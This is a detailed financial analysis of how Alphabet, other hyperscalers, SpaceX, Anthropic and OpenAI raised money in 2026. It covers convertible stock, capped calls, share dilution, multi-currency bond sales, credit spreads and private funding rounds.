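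If Alphabet had raised the same $19.25 billion by selling ordinary shares at the June prices, it would have issued about 54.5 million shares. With the convertible stock, it will issue between 43.6 million and 54.5 million, so it is paying $3.5 billion in dividends for the chance to issue up to 10.9 million fewer shares.

Any advantage the convertible holders get over ordinary shareholders comes at the expense of Alphabet's other owners. Unless Alphabet's shares are above roughly $418 in 2029, its existing owners would have done better if the company had sold ordinary shares instead, even before counting the cost of the capped call. Alphabet may have wanted the convertible stock anyway because it appeals to investors who want income. Selling another $19 billion of ordinary shares in the same week might also have required a larger discount.

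### How the capped call limits dilution

If Alphabet's share price rises above $444.05, the shares it gives preferred holders in 2029 will be worth more than $1,000. To offset part of that cost, Alphabet bought capped call options from a group of banks, including some of the underwriters or their affiliates. A call option pays its owner when a share price rises above a set level, the strike price. A capped call costs less than an ordinary one because its payout stops growing once the share price reaches a second, higher level.

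The Series A options have a strike price of $444.05 and a cap of $532.67, which is 50% above the offer price. They cover 2.2520 shares for each preferred share. If the share price is between the strike price and the cap when the options expire, the banks owe Alphabet the difference between the share price and the strike price on each share covered. The banks normally pay in Alphabet shares, which reduces the number of new shares in the market.

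If Alphabet's stock is at $500, for example, the banks owe $55.95 on each of the 2.2520 shares, or $126 in total, which is enough to buy 0.2520 shares at that price. Alphabet gives the preferred holder 2.2520 shares and gets 0.2520 back from the banks, so on net it gives up exactly two shares, worth $1,000.

| Class A price | Shares Alphabet gives the holder | Shares it gets from the banks | Net shares given | Net value given |
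|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 2.5000 | 0 | 2.5000 | $1,000 |
| $444.05 | 2.2520 | 0 | 2.2520 | $1,000 |
| $500 | 2.2520 | 0.2520 | 2.0000 | $1,000 |
| $532.67 | 2.2520 | 0.3747 | 1.8773 | $1,000 |
| $600 | 2.2520 | 0.3326 | 1.9194 | $1,152 |

The capped call thus raises the top of the share-price range in which Alphabet gives up exactly $1,000 of shares from $444 to $533. Above $533, the banks' payment stays at about $200 per preferred share, so further gains cost Alphabet again. The capped call doesn't change the preferred holders' payout.

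Alphabet paid $1.011 billion for the capped calls on both series, according to its second-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026). It can get back at most about $3.8 billion. It recovers the cost if the Class A price reaches about $467 and Class C rises by a similar percentage, and it loses the full amount if the prices end up below the strikes. Alphabet also depends on the banks being able to pay in 2029, because they have put up no collateral.

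The capped call doesn't reduce the maximum number of shares Alphabet might have to issue. Alphabet would issue the most shares if its share price were below the June offer price, but the capped call pays out only if the shares have risen by more than 25%.

### How much did the raise dilute existing owners?

Alphabet had 12,116 million shares at the end of March: 5,824 million Class A, 836 million Class B and 5,456 million Class C. These prospectus figures are the best starting point for calculating dilution. Alphabet also gave a total of 12,284 million shares after the public offering, but its figures for the three classes add up to 12,166 million.

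| Source of new shares | Number | Compared with 12,116 million existing shares |
|---|---|---|
| Public sale of Class A and Class C shares | 58.6 million | 0.48% |
| Berkshire Hathaway | 28.6 million | 0.24% |
| Convertible stock, in 2029 | 43.6–54.5 million | 0.36–0.45% |
| Total without the at-the-market program | 130.7–141.6 million | 1.08–1.17% |
| At-the-market program, if Alphabet sold all $40bn at the June offer prices | About 113 million | 0.93% |
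| Total | 244–255 million | 2.0–2.1% |

Someone who owned 1% of Alphabet before the raise would own about 0.988% after the conversion in 2029, or 0.979% if Alphabet also used the whole program. Both figures are based on the largest number of convertible shares and no other changes in the share count.

Morningstar estimated that the headline amount would dilute earnings per share by about 2%, which fits this calculation. But after adjusting for the tax part of the program and for the capped calls, it put the effective dilution at less than 1%, which seems slightly too low. At the original $80 billion size, the public sales, Berkshire's purchase and the convertible stock would have added about 0.9%, and the $10 billion of the program that Morningstar still counted another 0.2%. Alphabet then enlarged the public sales. The final deal comes to just over 1% without any of the program, even if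 the Class A price in 2029 is exactly at the cap, where the capped call saves the most shares.

Even a record share sale diluted Alphabet's shareholders only slightly, because the company's shares were worth about $4.4 trillion at June 2 closing prices.

The raise more than reversed the 2025 decline in Alphabet's share count. Buybacks had cut the count from 12.211 billion to 12.088 billion that year, but by the end of June 2026 it had risen to 12.230 billion, and the convertible stock had not yet added any shares.

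The timing was good for long-term shareholders. Alphabet bought back 164 million shares in the first half of 2025 for $28.6 billion, or about $174 each. A year later it sold 87 million shares to the public and Berkshire at about twice that price.

### How much was new money for the buildout?

The main disagreement about the size of the raise is over taxes on employees' shares. Suppose an employee receives 100 Alphabet shares worth $350 each and owes 40% tax on them, an illustrative rate. Alphabet keeps 40 shares, gives the employee 60 and pays the $14,000 tax from its own cash. With the at-the-market program, it does the same and then sells 40 new shares on the stock market to replace the $14,000.

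The employee still gets 60 shares. Compared with the old method, Alphabet has $14,000 more cash and 40 more shares outstanding. Alphabet said the approach would mimic the "sell to cover" method, in which a company delivers all the shares and some are sold to pay the tax. It expected to use about $30 billion of the program's proceeds for its 2026 tax payments and any remainder for general purposes.

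Morningstar considered this $30 billion an administrative change, so it left it out of its $50 billion figure. This view has some merit. Ordinary sell-to-cover would put the same number of new shares on the market, and few people would describe that as Alphabet raising $30 billion for AI. The tax payments are also a cost of paying employees that Alphabet would have with or without the buildout.

But the program covers taxes that Alphabet would otherwise pay with its own cash, which it can instead spend on data centers. These taxes made up $30 billion of its roughly $51 billion shortfall. If new shareholders cover the taxes, Alphabet needs to borrow $30 billion less, just as if they had paid for chips directly.

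The old method also works much like a share buyback, because Alphabet spends cash and issues fewer shares. Selling new shares to replace the cash cancels that effect. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet spent $12.1 billion on payments related to employees' share awards, more than twice as much as a year earlier.

Alphabet had raised about $50 billion by the end of June. If it also sells all $40 billion of shares under the program, outside investors will have provided about $90 billion that could go toward the buildout, and that Alphabet would otherwise have had to find elsewhere or not spend.

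By the end of June, Alphabet had received $49.6 billion after fees and expenses. The capped calls reduced the amount it could spend to about $48.6 billion.

Alphabet said it would use the proceeds for "general corporate purposes", including AI infrastructure, so it could spend the money on almost anything, not only data centers. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet generated $84.9 billion of cash from operations and spent $80.6 billion on property and equipment, so its operating cash still covered the buildout. It also spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions, mostly the cybersecurity company Wiz, and $22.1 billion on securities without a public market price, such as stakes in private companies.

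Some of the money raised in June could therefore be seen as replacing cash that Alphabet had spent on acquisitions. Alphabet's need for outside money to pay for data centers became clearer in the third quarter, when its capital expenditure exceeded cash from operations.

### What happened to the share price and the program

Alphabet's shares fell 4% on news of the raise, which Morningstar called an overreaction. Dilution alone can't explain the fall, because a company that sells shares at close to their market price receives cash worth about as much as the stake it sells. Compared with the closing prices on June 2, the discounts to the public and Berkshire cost existing owners less than $0.7 billion, while the 4% fall cut Alphabet's market value by about $175 billion.

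Investors may have worried about how Alphabet would spend the money, or taken the sale as a sign that its managers thought the shares were expensive. Morningstar saw a clear signal that Alphabet planned to increase its AI investment substantially, and welcomed this because it expected high returns. Shareholders who expected lower returns would have had a reason to sell.

Trading linked to the convertible stock may also have moved the share price. Alphabet warned in its prospectus that some investors might sell ordinary shares to buy the convertible stock. Others might buy the convertible stock and bet against the ordinary shares to limit their risk, which pushes the share price down. The banks that sold the capped calls were expected to hedge in a way that would support the price. These effects can't be separated from the general fall in technology stocks around that time.

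Morningstar kept its fair value estimate at $433 a share. If that estimate was right, Alphabet sold its ordinary shares about 18% too cheaply, and the public and Berkshire gained about $7 billion at the expense of existing owners. That would be a much larger cost than the discounts.

By the autumn, the June price looked good for Alphabet. Its Class A shares closed at $324.89 on October 28, 8.5% below the offer price, and fell another 10% to $290.91 in trading after that day's results, according to the Chinese report *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (凤凰网, 2026). Revenue was slightly below analysts' expectations and earnings per share were far below them, partly because Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its investments. Some analysts had also expected advertising to grow faster (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). These reasons for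 the drop had little to do with the June share sale.

At $290.91 each, the new Class A shares Berkshire bought from Alphabet were worth about 17% less than it had paid. Buyers of Series A stock were better protected. If the share price were still $290.91 in May 2029, they would receive shares worth about $819 for each $1,000 invested, and dividends would bring their total to just over $1,000.

Alphabet had promised its underwriters not to use the at-the-market program until it reported its second-quarter results or 60 days had passed, and it had sold no shares through the program by June 30. It sold $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter, very probably through the program, since the public offering and Berkshire's purchase had closed in early June and the underwriters had already used all their options.

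If so, Alphabet had used about 31% of the program by the end of September and had raised about $62 billion before fees from all four parts. It would have to sell another $17.6 billion of shares in the fourth quarter to reach the $30 billion it had planned for 2026 taxes.

The lower share price means these later sales would dilute existing owners more. Alphabet would have to issue about 95 million shares at $290.91 to raise the remaining $27.6 billion, compared with about 78 million at the June offer prices. Unlike the public offering, the program lets Alphabet wait for a better price, as long as it can pay the taxes from its own cash or by borrowing in the meantime.

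## How did the bond sales on three continents work, and what did they cost?

The hyperscalers raised far more from bonds than from shares. They had sold about $296 billion of bonds in 2026 by early November, including $67 billion in one week, according to Goldman Sachs figures in 财联社's *高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026), a Chinese news-agency report. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds on October 29, its first US bond sale since 2017.

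### From the first orders to the final price

A company usually splits a large bond sale into several separate bonds, called tranches, each with its own maturity and interest rate. The sale can then attract both a fund that wants its money back in two years and an insurer that wants income for 40. Microsoft sold ten tranches. A large listed company can register its bonds with the US securities regulator on the day it offers them, as Oracle did on November 2, and finish taking orders within hours.

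The underwriting banks first announce price guidance, a provisional spread over government bonds that is usually higher than the company hopes to pay. Microsoft's guidance for its 40-year bond was up to 1.35 percentage points over US government bonds (Treasuries), according to 张 in *微软时隔逾九年重返美国高评级债市，拟筹资至少250亿美元，盘前涨幅收窄至1.3%*.

Investors then say how much they would buy, and the banks record the orders in an order book. If there are many more orders than bonds, the banks lower the spread until some investors drop out. The company may also borrow more than it planned, as Nvidia did in June. Microsoft had not settled the size when it opened its order book, according to *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Azhar, 2026).

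*Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026) reported that investors ordered more than four times as many bonds as Microsoft sold. But order books tend to exaggerate demand, because investors who expect to get only part of their order often ask for more than they want. The banks arranging a sale may also place orders. *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the arranging banks placed some of the roughly $5 billion of early orders when Alphabet sold its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars in November.

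Finally, the company and its banks set the spread, the size and the coupon, which is the yearly interest as a percentage of the bond's face value. If the bond sells for slightly less than face value, its yield is slightly higher than the coupon. Meta's euro bond due in 2065 has a coupon of 6.4%, but investors paid 99.446% of face value, so it yields about 6.44%.

A company selling billions of dollars of bonds at once usually has to offer a higher yield than its existing bonds of similar maturity, because investors could otherwise buy those instead. This extra yield is called the new-issue concession. Figures in *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026) suggest that Microsoft's concession was 21 basis points. Its existing bond due in 2057 traded at 0.74 percentage points over Treasuries that week, and it sold a new bond due in 2056 at 0.95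 percentage points over.

Some of that gap may reflect the old bond's low price rather than a concession. The old bond pays only 4.5% and trades well below face value, so its buyers pay less for the same claim if Microsoft defaults. But its spread had already risen by about 15 basis points since the start of October, so waiting a month may have added to Microsoft's costs beyond the concession. The new five-, 10- and 30-year bonds lost a little value the next day, after disappointing results from Amazon and Intel, and their spreads rose by 2 to 3 basis points.

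Small differences in spread cost a lot on sales this large. An extra 0.4 percentage points on $10 billion costs $40 million a year, or $1.2 billion over 30 years, and the company keeps paying it even if spreads fall the week after the sale. Still, $40 million is only about 0.02% of what Amazon planned to spend on its buildout in 2026, so a higher spread alone is unlikely to make a hyperscaler cancel a data center.

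### Why an American company borrows in yen or euros

Alphabet borrowed in eight currencies in 2026. By June it had sold bonds in US and Canadian dollars, yen, euros, Swiss francs and sterling, including a ¥576.5 billion sale in Japan. It added Hong Kong and Singapore dollars in November. Brill counted $45 billion of US dollar bonds from Alphabet for the year. Alphabet sold $25 billion of those in August, so only about $20 billion of the $52 billion it had raised by early June was in US dollars.

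The main advantage of borrowing abroad is that it brings in new lenders. Many insurers and pension funds prefer bonds in the currency they will owe their customers. Funds also limit how much they lend to any one company or industry, so a hyperscaler that keeps borrowing from the same American investors may have to offer a higher interest rate each time.

Interest rates may also be lower in another currency. Meta's euro bonds had lower coupons than the dollar bonds of similar maturity it sold a day earlier, according to *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* (Rijo, 2026). A lower coupon doesn't guarantee a cheaper loan, though, because exchange rates change.

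Suppose a company borrows €1 billion for five years at one percentage point less than it would pay in dollars, and a euro costs $1.16. The company saves about $11.6 million a year in interest, or $58 million in total. If the euro has risen to $1.22 when the loan is due, the company must repay $60 million more than it received, which is more than it saved in interest.

The company can avoid this risk with a currency swap, a contract in which a bank takes over the euro payments in exchange for dollar payments. But the bank sets the dollar payments using interest rates in both currencies, so most of the apparent saving disappears. Companies with large sales in Europe can instead pay the interest and repay the loan with the euros they earn there.

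### Who lends money for 100 years?

Alphabet's 100-year sterling bond will last far longer than the chips it helped pay for. The natural buyers are life insurers and pension funds, which owe people money for many decades and want investments that pay out over a similar period. Insurers and pension funds in the United States were also turning to technology companies' debt, according to *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?* (Baird-Remba, 2026).

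These buyers are mostly betting that Alphabet will still be able to pay its debts in the 2060s, and its condition in the 2120s matters less. If a 100-year bond costs £1,000 and yields 6%, a rate chosen for illustration, about £900 of the price pays for the interest due in the first 40 years. The promise of £1,000 in a century is worth just £3 today.

The more immediate danger is a rise in interest rates. If yields on such bonds rise from 6% to 7%, the 100-year bond loses about 14% of its value, compared with 12% for a 30-year bond. If yields fall to 5%, the 100-year bond gains 20%, compared with 15%. These larger swings may suit an insurer whose obligations rise and fall in value in the same way, since changes in the bond's value offset some of the changes in its obligations.

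With a 100-year bond, Alphabet avoids the risk of having to refinance the debt during a crisis. But a company borrowing at a fixed 6% would pay six times the original loan in interest over the century, most of it long after replacing the data center's first chips.

### Why borrowing was cheap in June

The average spread on US corporate bonds in June was close to its lowest in decades, according to *Wall Street Is Rushing to Fund the AI Bonanza*. Spreads on 10-year bonds from Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft were below the investment-grade average, and Meta's was slightly above it.

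Most of these companies were very profitable and had little debt compared with their earnings, so few investors expected them to default. Jordan Chalfin, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, thought hyperscalers' spreads generally reflected the risk of overbuilding. Spreads could reflect that risk and still be below the market average, because companies with such high credit ratings might otherwise have paid even less.

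Demand for bonds was strong in general. US companies had sold $1.23 trillion of them in the first five months of 2026, 21% more than a year earlier, as Ma reported, yet spreads had stayed low. Investors who care about total yield, such as insurers, may accept a small spread when Treasury yields are high.

Oracle was the exception, with bonds that traded like high-yield debt despite their investment-grade rating. It had issued $43 billion of bonds since September 2025, and analysts expected that over the next several years it would spend tens of billions of dollars more than it took in. Still, its bonds had recently gained value along with the rest of the market.

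Like Nvidia, SpaceX ended up selling $25 billion of bonds, more than the $20 billion it had planned in June, according to Atkins.

### How AI bonds split from the rest of the market

The first clear sign of trouble came in July, when the spread on Alphabet's 10-year bonds rose by 0.12 percentage points in one week and Meta's by 0.16, while the average for investment-grade bonds rose by only 0.02, according to 赵, in *AI债务泡沫要破了？*. Jeffrey Papai, a credit trader at Goldman Sachs, said investors were struggling to absorb the $75 billion of AI-related bonds sold in the previous month. He thought $25 billion of new bonds was now enough to strain the market, whereas it had once taken more than $75 billion. That is only his impression, but the jump in Alphabet's and Meta's spreads supports it.

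Alphabet had to offer a large concession in August to sell its $25 billion of dollar bonds, according to BNY, a bank cited in Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). By September, Reuters reported, investors were hesitating over AI companies' bonds while competing for those of banks, insurers and industrial firms. Loren Moran, a portfolio manager at Wellington Management, said recent bonds to fund pharmaceutical and insurance takeovers had needed little or no concession.

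John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, had seen some bonds from companies rated AA or A trade as if they were rated BBB or BB, according to Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*. BBB is the lowest tier of investment grade, and BB, just below it, is the highest tier of high yield. Queen doubted that higher spreads would slow the borrowing, because managers who expect AI to return 30% to 50% a year may not care about another 50 or 100 basis points of interest.

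The split looks much smaller in market averages. In mid-October, leaving out nine large AI-related companies lowered the average investment-grade spread by only 2 to 2.5 basis points, according to Papai's figures, reported in 鉅亨網's *高盛示警：AI債券發行空窗期即將結束！1500億美元融資潮恐衝擊信用債市* (2026). A year earlier, leaving them out had raised it by half a basis point. The nine companies made up just over 6% of the market by value, so even a large rise in their spreads has little effect on the average.

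### Were investors afraid of defaults or just too many bonds?

Portfolio managers told Reuters that they were worried about how much the companies would borrow, and how unpredictably, rather than about defaults. Goldman Sachs expected hyperscalers to sell a record $420 billion of bonds in 2027, so investors who bought in September could expect many later chances to buy, perhaps at better prices.

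Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, disagreed. He pointed to credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. Their price had risen for hyperscalers but stayed steady for banks, which issue more bonds than any other industry. If a large supply of bonds were the problem, Slok reasoned, the price should have risen for banks too.

But banks borrow largely to replace old bonds, so their investors have repayments to reinvest. Hyperscalers and chipmakers had about $45 billion of bonds due in 2027 and 2028, compared with about $180 billion for banks, according to 卜 in *高盛警告：AI债务市场进入“风暴眼”，短暂喘息之后将迎来更大冲击*. Nearly every new hyperscaler bond therefore has to be bought with new money, and the steady price of insuring bank debt is a poor guide to the effect of that extra demand for money.

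Microsoft's sale also suggests that supply mattered. Its guidance on the 40-year bond was level with Alphabet's and Amazon's comparable bonds, even though only Microsoft has the top AAA rating from both Moody's and S&P (Bloomberg, relayed in InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026)). If investors had cared only about the risk of default, Microsoft should have had a clear advantage. However, the final spread may have been lower than the guidance.

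Fear of default clearly added to Oracle's borrowing costs. In late October, insuring $10 million of its debt for a year cost about $275,000, compared with $116,000 for Meta's. Under the common assumption that lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, the Oracle price would cover expected losses at a default risk of about 4.6% a year. The real risk is probably lower because sellers of this insurance also want a profit.

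### The rush in late October and November

AI companies sold almost no large bonds in September and the first half of October. Papai expected this lull to narrow spreads, but he advised investors to sell during any rally because much more borrowing was coming in 2027.

Microsoft, Oracle and Meta sold bonds within a week, starting on October 29. Goldman credit strategist Amanda Lynam gave two reasons for the rush, according to 华尔街见闻's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026). The hyperscalers' combined free cash flow had turned negative in the third quarter, and some companies were borrowing early for 2027 because they feared that investors might become less willing to lend. Meta said in a filing that it needed to secure money before competitors used up the available sources.

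Investors demanded extra yield because AI companies were borrowing in a hurry. The companies' new bonds carried an average concession of about 18 basis points in early November, compared with less than 7 for other companies. AI companies' average since the start of 2025 had been about 8 basis points. On Microsoft's $25 billion, an 18-point concession would come to $45 million a year.

The table gives the interest rates on the main sales. Rates in different currencies aren't directly comparable, because government bonds in those currencies have different yields.

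| Company | Sale | Maturities | Interest rates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $25bn, October 29 | 5, 10 and 30 years, among others | 5.20%, 5.55% and 6.25% | Atkins |
| Oracle | $10bn, November 2 | 2 to 20 years | 7.00% to 8.65% | 金融界; EconoTimes |
| Meta | €9bn, November 4 | 2031 to 2065 | 4.30% to 6.40% | Rijo |
| Alphabet | Hong Kong dollars, November 12 | 2, 5 and 10 years | 4.35%, 4.70% and 5.20% | EconoTimes |
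| Alphabet | Singapore dollars, November 12 | 2, 5, 10 and 30 years | From 2.5% | EconoTimes |

Among companies borrowing in dollars, Oracle paid by far the most. 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血* (2026) put the guidance for its 20-year bond at about 3.6 points over Treasuries, and EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026) reported final coupons of up to 8.65%. If 20-year Treasuries yielded about 5.3%, as 30-year ones did a few days earlier, Oracle's longest bond priced about 3.35 points over Treasuries. That is about 2.4 points more than Microsoft paid for 30 years, or an extra $240 million a year in interest on every $10 billion borrowed.

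The average high-yield spread was about 3.24 points at the time, by Goldman's figures. In June, Oracle's bonds had traded like the safest high-yield debt, but now its longest bond had about the same spread as the average high-yield bond. The comparison is slightly unfair to Oracle because high-yield bonds usually have shorter maturities, and lenders tend to want a higher spread for longer ones. But S&P rated the new bonds BBB−, so a single downgrade would make them speculative grade on its scale.

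Meta attracted €53 billion of orders for its €9 billion sale, a record for a euro bond. It still paid about 1.4 times what Alphabet had paid to borrow in euros (Ehsan, 2026), and those generous terms may partly explain the demand. S&P had lowered its outlook for Meta's credit rating in late October, citing commitments that don't appear on Meta's balance sheet. Interest on the euro bonds will cost Meta €479 million a year, according to Rijo, and the banks received a one-time fee of €19.5 million.

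The S&P 500 fell 4.4% on November 5, the day after Meta priced its euro bonds, as investors feared that newly elected Democrats would restrict data centers. Lynam expected spreads to keep rising until early December. Alphabet's bond sales in Hong Kong and Singapore a week after the drop showed that a strong borrower could still find buyers.

The change in average spreads after that is less clear. Goldman put them at 89 basis points on November 4. Brill put them in the high 70s in an article published on November 30, which would mean they had fallen. But he also wrote that Microsoft hadn't issued any debt in 2026, so at least some of his figures were probably a month or more old.

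### How much each company borrowed

Brill's total of $229 billion for the hyperscalers therefore leaves out the rush that began on October 29. Adding Goldman's $67 billion for that week gives $296 billion, which matches Goldman's total for the year. The table combines the two counts with the sizes of the individual sales.

| Company | Dollar bonds before October 29 | Bonds in other currencies before October 29 | Sold October 29 to November 4 | Total |
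|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $63bn | $36bn | None identified | $99bn |
| Alphabet | $45bn | $35bn | None identified | $80bn |
| Meta | $25bn | None | $25bn | $50bn |
| Oracle | $25bn | None | $10bn | $35bn |
| Microsoft | None | None | $25bn | $25bn |
| Not identified | – | – | $7bn | $7bn |
| Total | $158bn | $71bn | $67bn | $296bn |

华尔街见闻 named all five companies as sellers that week, so the unidentified $7 billion in bonds probably came from Amazon or Alphabet. The total excludes Alphabet's Hong Kong and Singapore bonds, which came later. It also excludes the $25 billion that Nvidia and SpaceX each borrowed, because Goldman's count covers only the five hyperscalers.

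Atkins counted $182 billion of hyperscaler bonds in the US market by October 30, about the sum of the $158 billion in the first column and Microsoft's $25 billion. Before the October rush, the five companies raised nearly a third of their bond money in currencies other than the dollar.

Goldman's forecast for 2026 had been too low. In September it forecast $420 billion for 2027, 60% more than it then expected for 2026, which implies a 2026 forecast of about $263 billion. The companies passed that with almost two months left in the year, and Goldman raised its 2027 forecast to $440 billion. By early November, dollar investment-grade corporate bonds had returned only 0.1 percentage points more than Treasuries in 2026.

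### Did AI borrowing raise interest rates for everyone?

A company's borrowing cost is the Treasury yield plus a spread, and the two can move in opposite directions. In 2017 Microsoft sold a 10-year bond at 3.3%, with a spread of 0.85 points. In October 2026 it paid 5.55%, with a spread of only 0.65 points. Its cost rose by 2.25 points because the 10-year Treasury yield had doubled from about 2.45% to 4.90%.

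The average investment-grade yield passed 6% by mid-October 2026, but the average spread over Treasuries had risen by just one basis point in two months. Spreads mattered more for AI companies, because theirs had risen by more than 50 basis points in a year, according to 卜. On $10 billion of borrowing, a 50-basis-point increase adds $50 million a year in interest, and each percentage point rise in Treasury yields adds $100 million.

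Kevin Warsh, chair of the US Federal Reserve, attributed those higher Treasury yields partly to the companies, along with a stronger economy and the Iran war. When the 10-year yield reached 5% in September, he said that hyperscalers were raising money and "the competition for capital is real", as quoted by Roytburg (2026) in *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*. Economists call this effect crowding out. If savers have a limited amount to lend, a large new borrower makes everyone else offer more interest.

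Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimated that the hyperscalers and Nvidia had borrowed about $320 billion in 2026 by September, including through special purpose vehicles that lease data centers. He converted their long-term borrowing into an equivalent amount of 10-year bonds, counting a 30-year bond more heavily because its price is more sensitive to interest rates. The result was $303 billion, or 68% of the US Treasury's new long-term borrowing over the same period. Pension funds and insurers buy both kinds of debt, and *What long-end crowding on the yield curve means for the Fed* (Campbell, 2026) describes the growing competition for long-dated Treasuries that results.

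AMRO, which monitors Asian economies, found that announcements of hyperscaler bonds raised the 10-year Treasury yield by nearly 4 basis points, according to Newsroom America. That is small compared with a yield of 5%. The effect of the whole buildout could be larger, because investors may have priced in borrowing they expected before it was announced.

There are also good reasons to doubt that AI borrowing was the main cause. The asset manager PIMCO thought its effect was overstated and attributed most of the rise to the Iran conflict and expectations that the Fed would raise interest rates, which it did in September, taking its main rate to between 3.75% and 4%. Most bond investors blamed the federal deficit, which Warsh didn't mention, perhaps because he prefers not to comment on Congress's decisions. The index provider MSCI argued that hyperscaler bonds had become a weaker substitute for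 Treasuries now that their spreads were closer to those of ordinary companies.

The timing also counts against a strong version of Warsh's claim. Average corporate yields rose above 6% while AI companies were selling almost no large bonds. Spreads had barely changed, so the increase came almost entirely from higher Treasury yields. Investors may have been preparing for the borrowing ahead, but rising policy rates are a simpler explanation.

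Other companies were not shut out of the bond market. US corporate bond sales reached $1.9 trillion by August, 30% more than a year earlier, and most borrowers outside AI paid low spreads and small concessions. Some may even have benefited from investors' reluctance to buy more AI debt. But AI borrowing could still crowd out other borrowers if it raises Treasury yields, because everyone, including homebuyers and the government, would then pay more to borrow even if corporate spreads stayed the same.

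Warsh's actual claim that competition for capital "partly explains" the rise is therefore plausible. The evidence supports a small effect on Treasury yields better than a large one, and it doesn't support the idea that hyperscalers were taking credit away from other investment-grade companies. *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh’s warning to AI investors* (Estrada, 2026) reports that in October he warned that higher borrowing costs could hurt the AI boom too.

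## How did SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI raise such large sums?

SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI raised most of their money by selling shares, because they lacked the kind of profits that let Amazon and Microsoft borrow cheaply. Between March and November 2026, investors paid or promised them about $390 billion: $183 billion for Anthropic, $122 billion for OpenAI and $86 billion for SpaceX.

The three companies could raise so much while giving up little ownership because investors valued them so highly. SpaceX sold less than 5% of its shares in its IPO, but raised almost three times the previous IPO record, the $29.4 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in 2019, according to Quartz (2026).

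### How a private round differs from an IPO

| | Private funding round | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who may buy | Investors the company chooses, mainly funds, other companies and wealthy people | Any investor, if the banks allot them shares |
| Who sets the price | The company and a few lead investors, by negotiation | The company and its banks, usually after collecting orders from many investors |
| What the company discloses | Whatever the investors ask for, usually in confidence | A public prospectus with accounts and a long list of risks |
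| When the company gets the money | Sometimes in installments or only if it meets conditions | All at once, within days |
| When holders can sell | Often not until the company lists, unless it agrees to an earlier sale | New buyers immediately, insiders after a lock-up period |

The valuation announced after a private round is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares. It is usually "post-money", meaning it includes the cash just raised. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, so the new investors valued the company at $900 billion before their investment and got about 6.7% of it.

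Only a few investors have to agree with such a valuation. The new shares also tend to be preferred stock, whose owners get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company fails or is sold cheaply. Ordinary shares lack this protection, so valuing them at the same price can overstate the company's value.

Preferred stock from private rounds normally converts into ordinary shares when a company lists. Of SpaceX's 12.5 billion pre-IPO shares, 6.7 billion started out as preferred stock, according to its June prospectus (*S-1/A#2*).

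### How much did investors pay in the private rounds?

The investment firms Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led Anthropic's May round. Amazon accounted for $5 billion of the $15 billion that hyperscalers had promised earlier. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also invested. Anthropic didn't say how much they invested or how much of the round's total it received at once.

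The hyperscalers' $15 billion made up 23% of the round, and the chipmakers also invested. Anthropic buys computing from some of these companies, so it will pay some of the money it raised back to its investors. For example, it had recently agreed to use up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon. It had also arranged to use chips in Colossus 1 and 2, SpaceX's data centers in and around Memphis.

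OpenAI's round in March was larger, but its investors were to pay in stages. Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank promised $30 billion each. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026), Nvidia and SoftBank each agreed to pay $10 billion on July 1 and another $10 billion on October 1. Other investors provided the remaining $12 billion, including $3 billion from individuals.

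The table shows when the money was due, assuming that OpenAI received everything without a later date or a condition when the round closed.

| Date | Investors | Amount due | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around March 31 | Amazon ($15bn), Nvidia ($10bn), SoftBank ($10bn) | $35bn | $35bn |
| Around March 31 | Other institutions and individuals | $12bn | $47bn |
| July 1 | Nvidia and SoftBank | $20bn | $67bn |
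| October 1 | Nvidia and SoftBank | $20bn | $87bn |
| After an IPO or a technological milestone | Amazon | $35bn | $122bn |

OpenAI probably received less than 40% of its $122 billion round at the start. Amazon and Nvidia, which supply it with computing and chips, promised $80 billion, about two-thirds of the total. Excluding Amazon's conditional $35 billion, the two suppliers promised just over half of the remaining $87 billion.

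### How SpaceX set its price

Most large companies start with a broad price range in an early filing and narrow it after talking to investors. They then hold a roadshow, a series of presentations to possible buyers, and set the final price based on the orders, as Stocktwits' *SpaceX Finalizes Blockbuster IPO Price at $135 Per Share, Raises Record $75B* describes.

On June 3, SpaceX announced that it expected to sell 555.6 million shares at $135 each, giving a single price rather than a price range. Renaissance Capital's *SpaceX sets terms for record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026) suggested that the single price and short roadshow might mean large investors had already promised to buy.

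The price wasn't completely fixed, however. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), a separate document for small investors in Europe, allowed a price of up to $162, or 20% more, and warned that anyone who offered less than $135 should not expect to get shares.

SpaceX wanted many small investors, so it offered shares to the public in 13 countries, including Germany, Japan, Australia and the United States. It set aside up to 10% of the original 555.6 million shares for small investors in seven European countries, who could place orders from June 5 to June 11. Everyone paid the same price per share. The banks also reserved up to 5% of the shares for employees and for people chosen by SpaceX's executives, who could choose friends and family.

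The underwriters took little risk. They did not have to buy any shares until they signed the underwriting agreement, which SpaceX expected to happen around June 11, after investors had placed their orders. They then had to buy every share, but were due to deliver the shares to investors just four days later.

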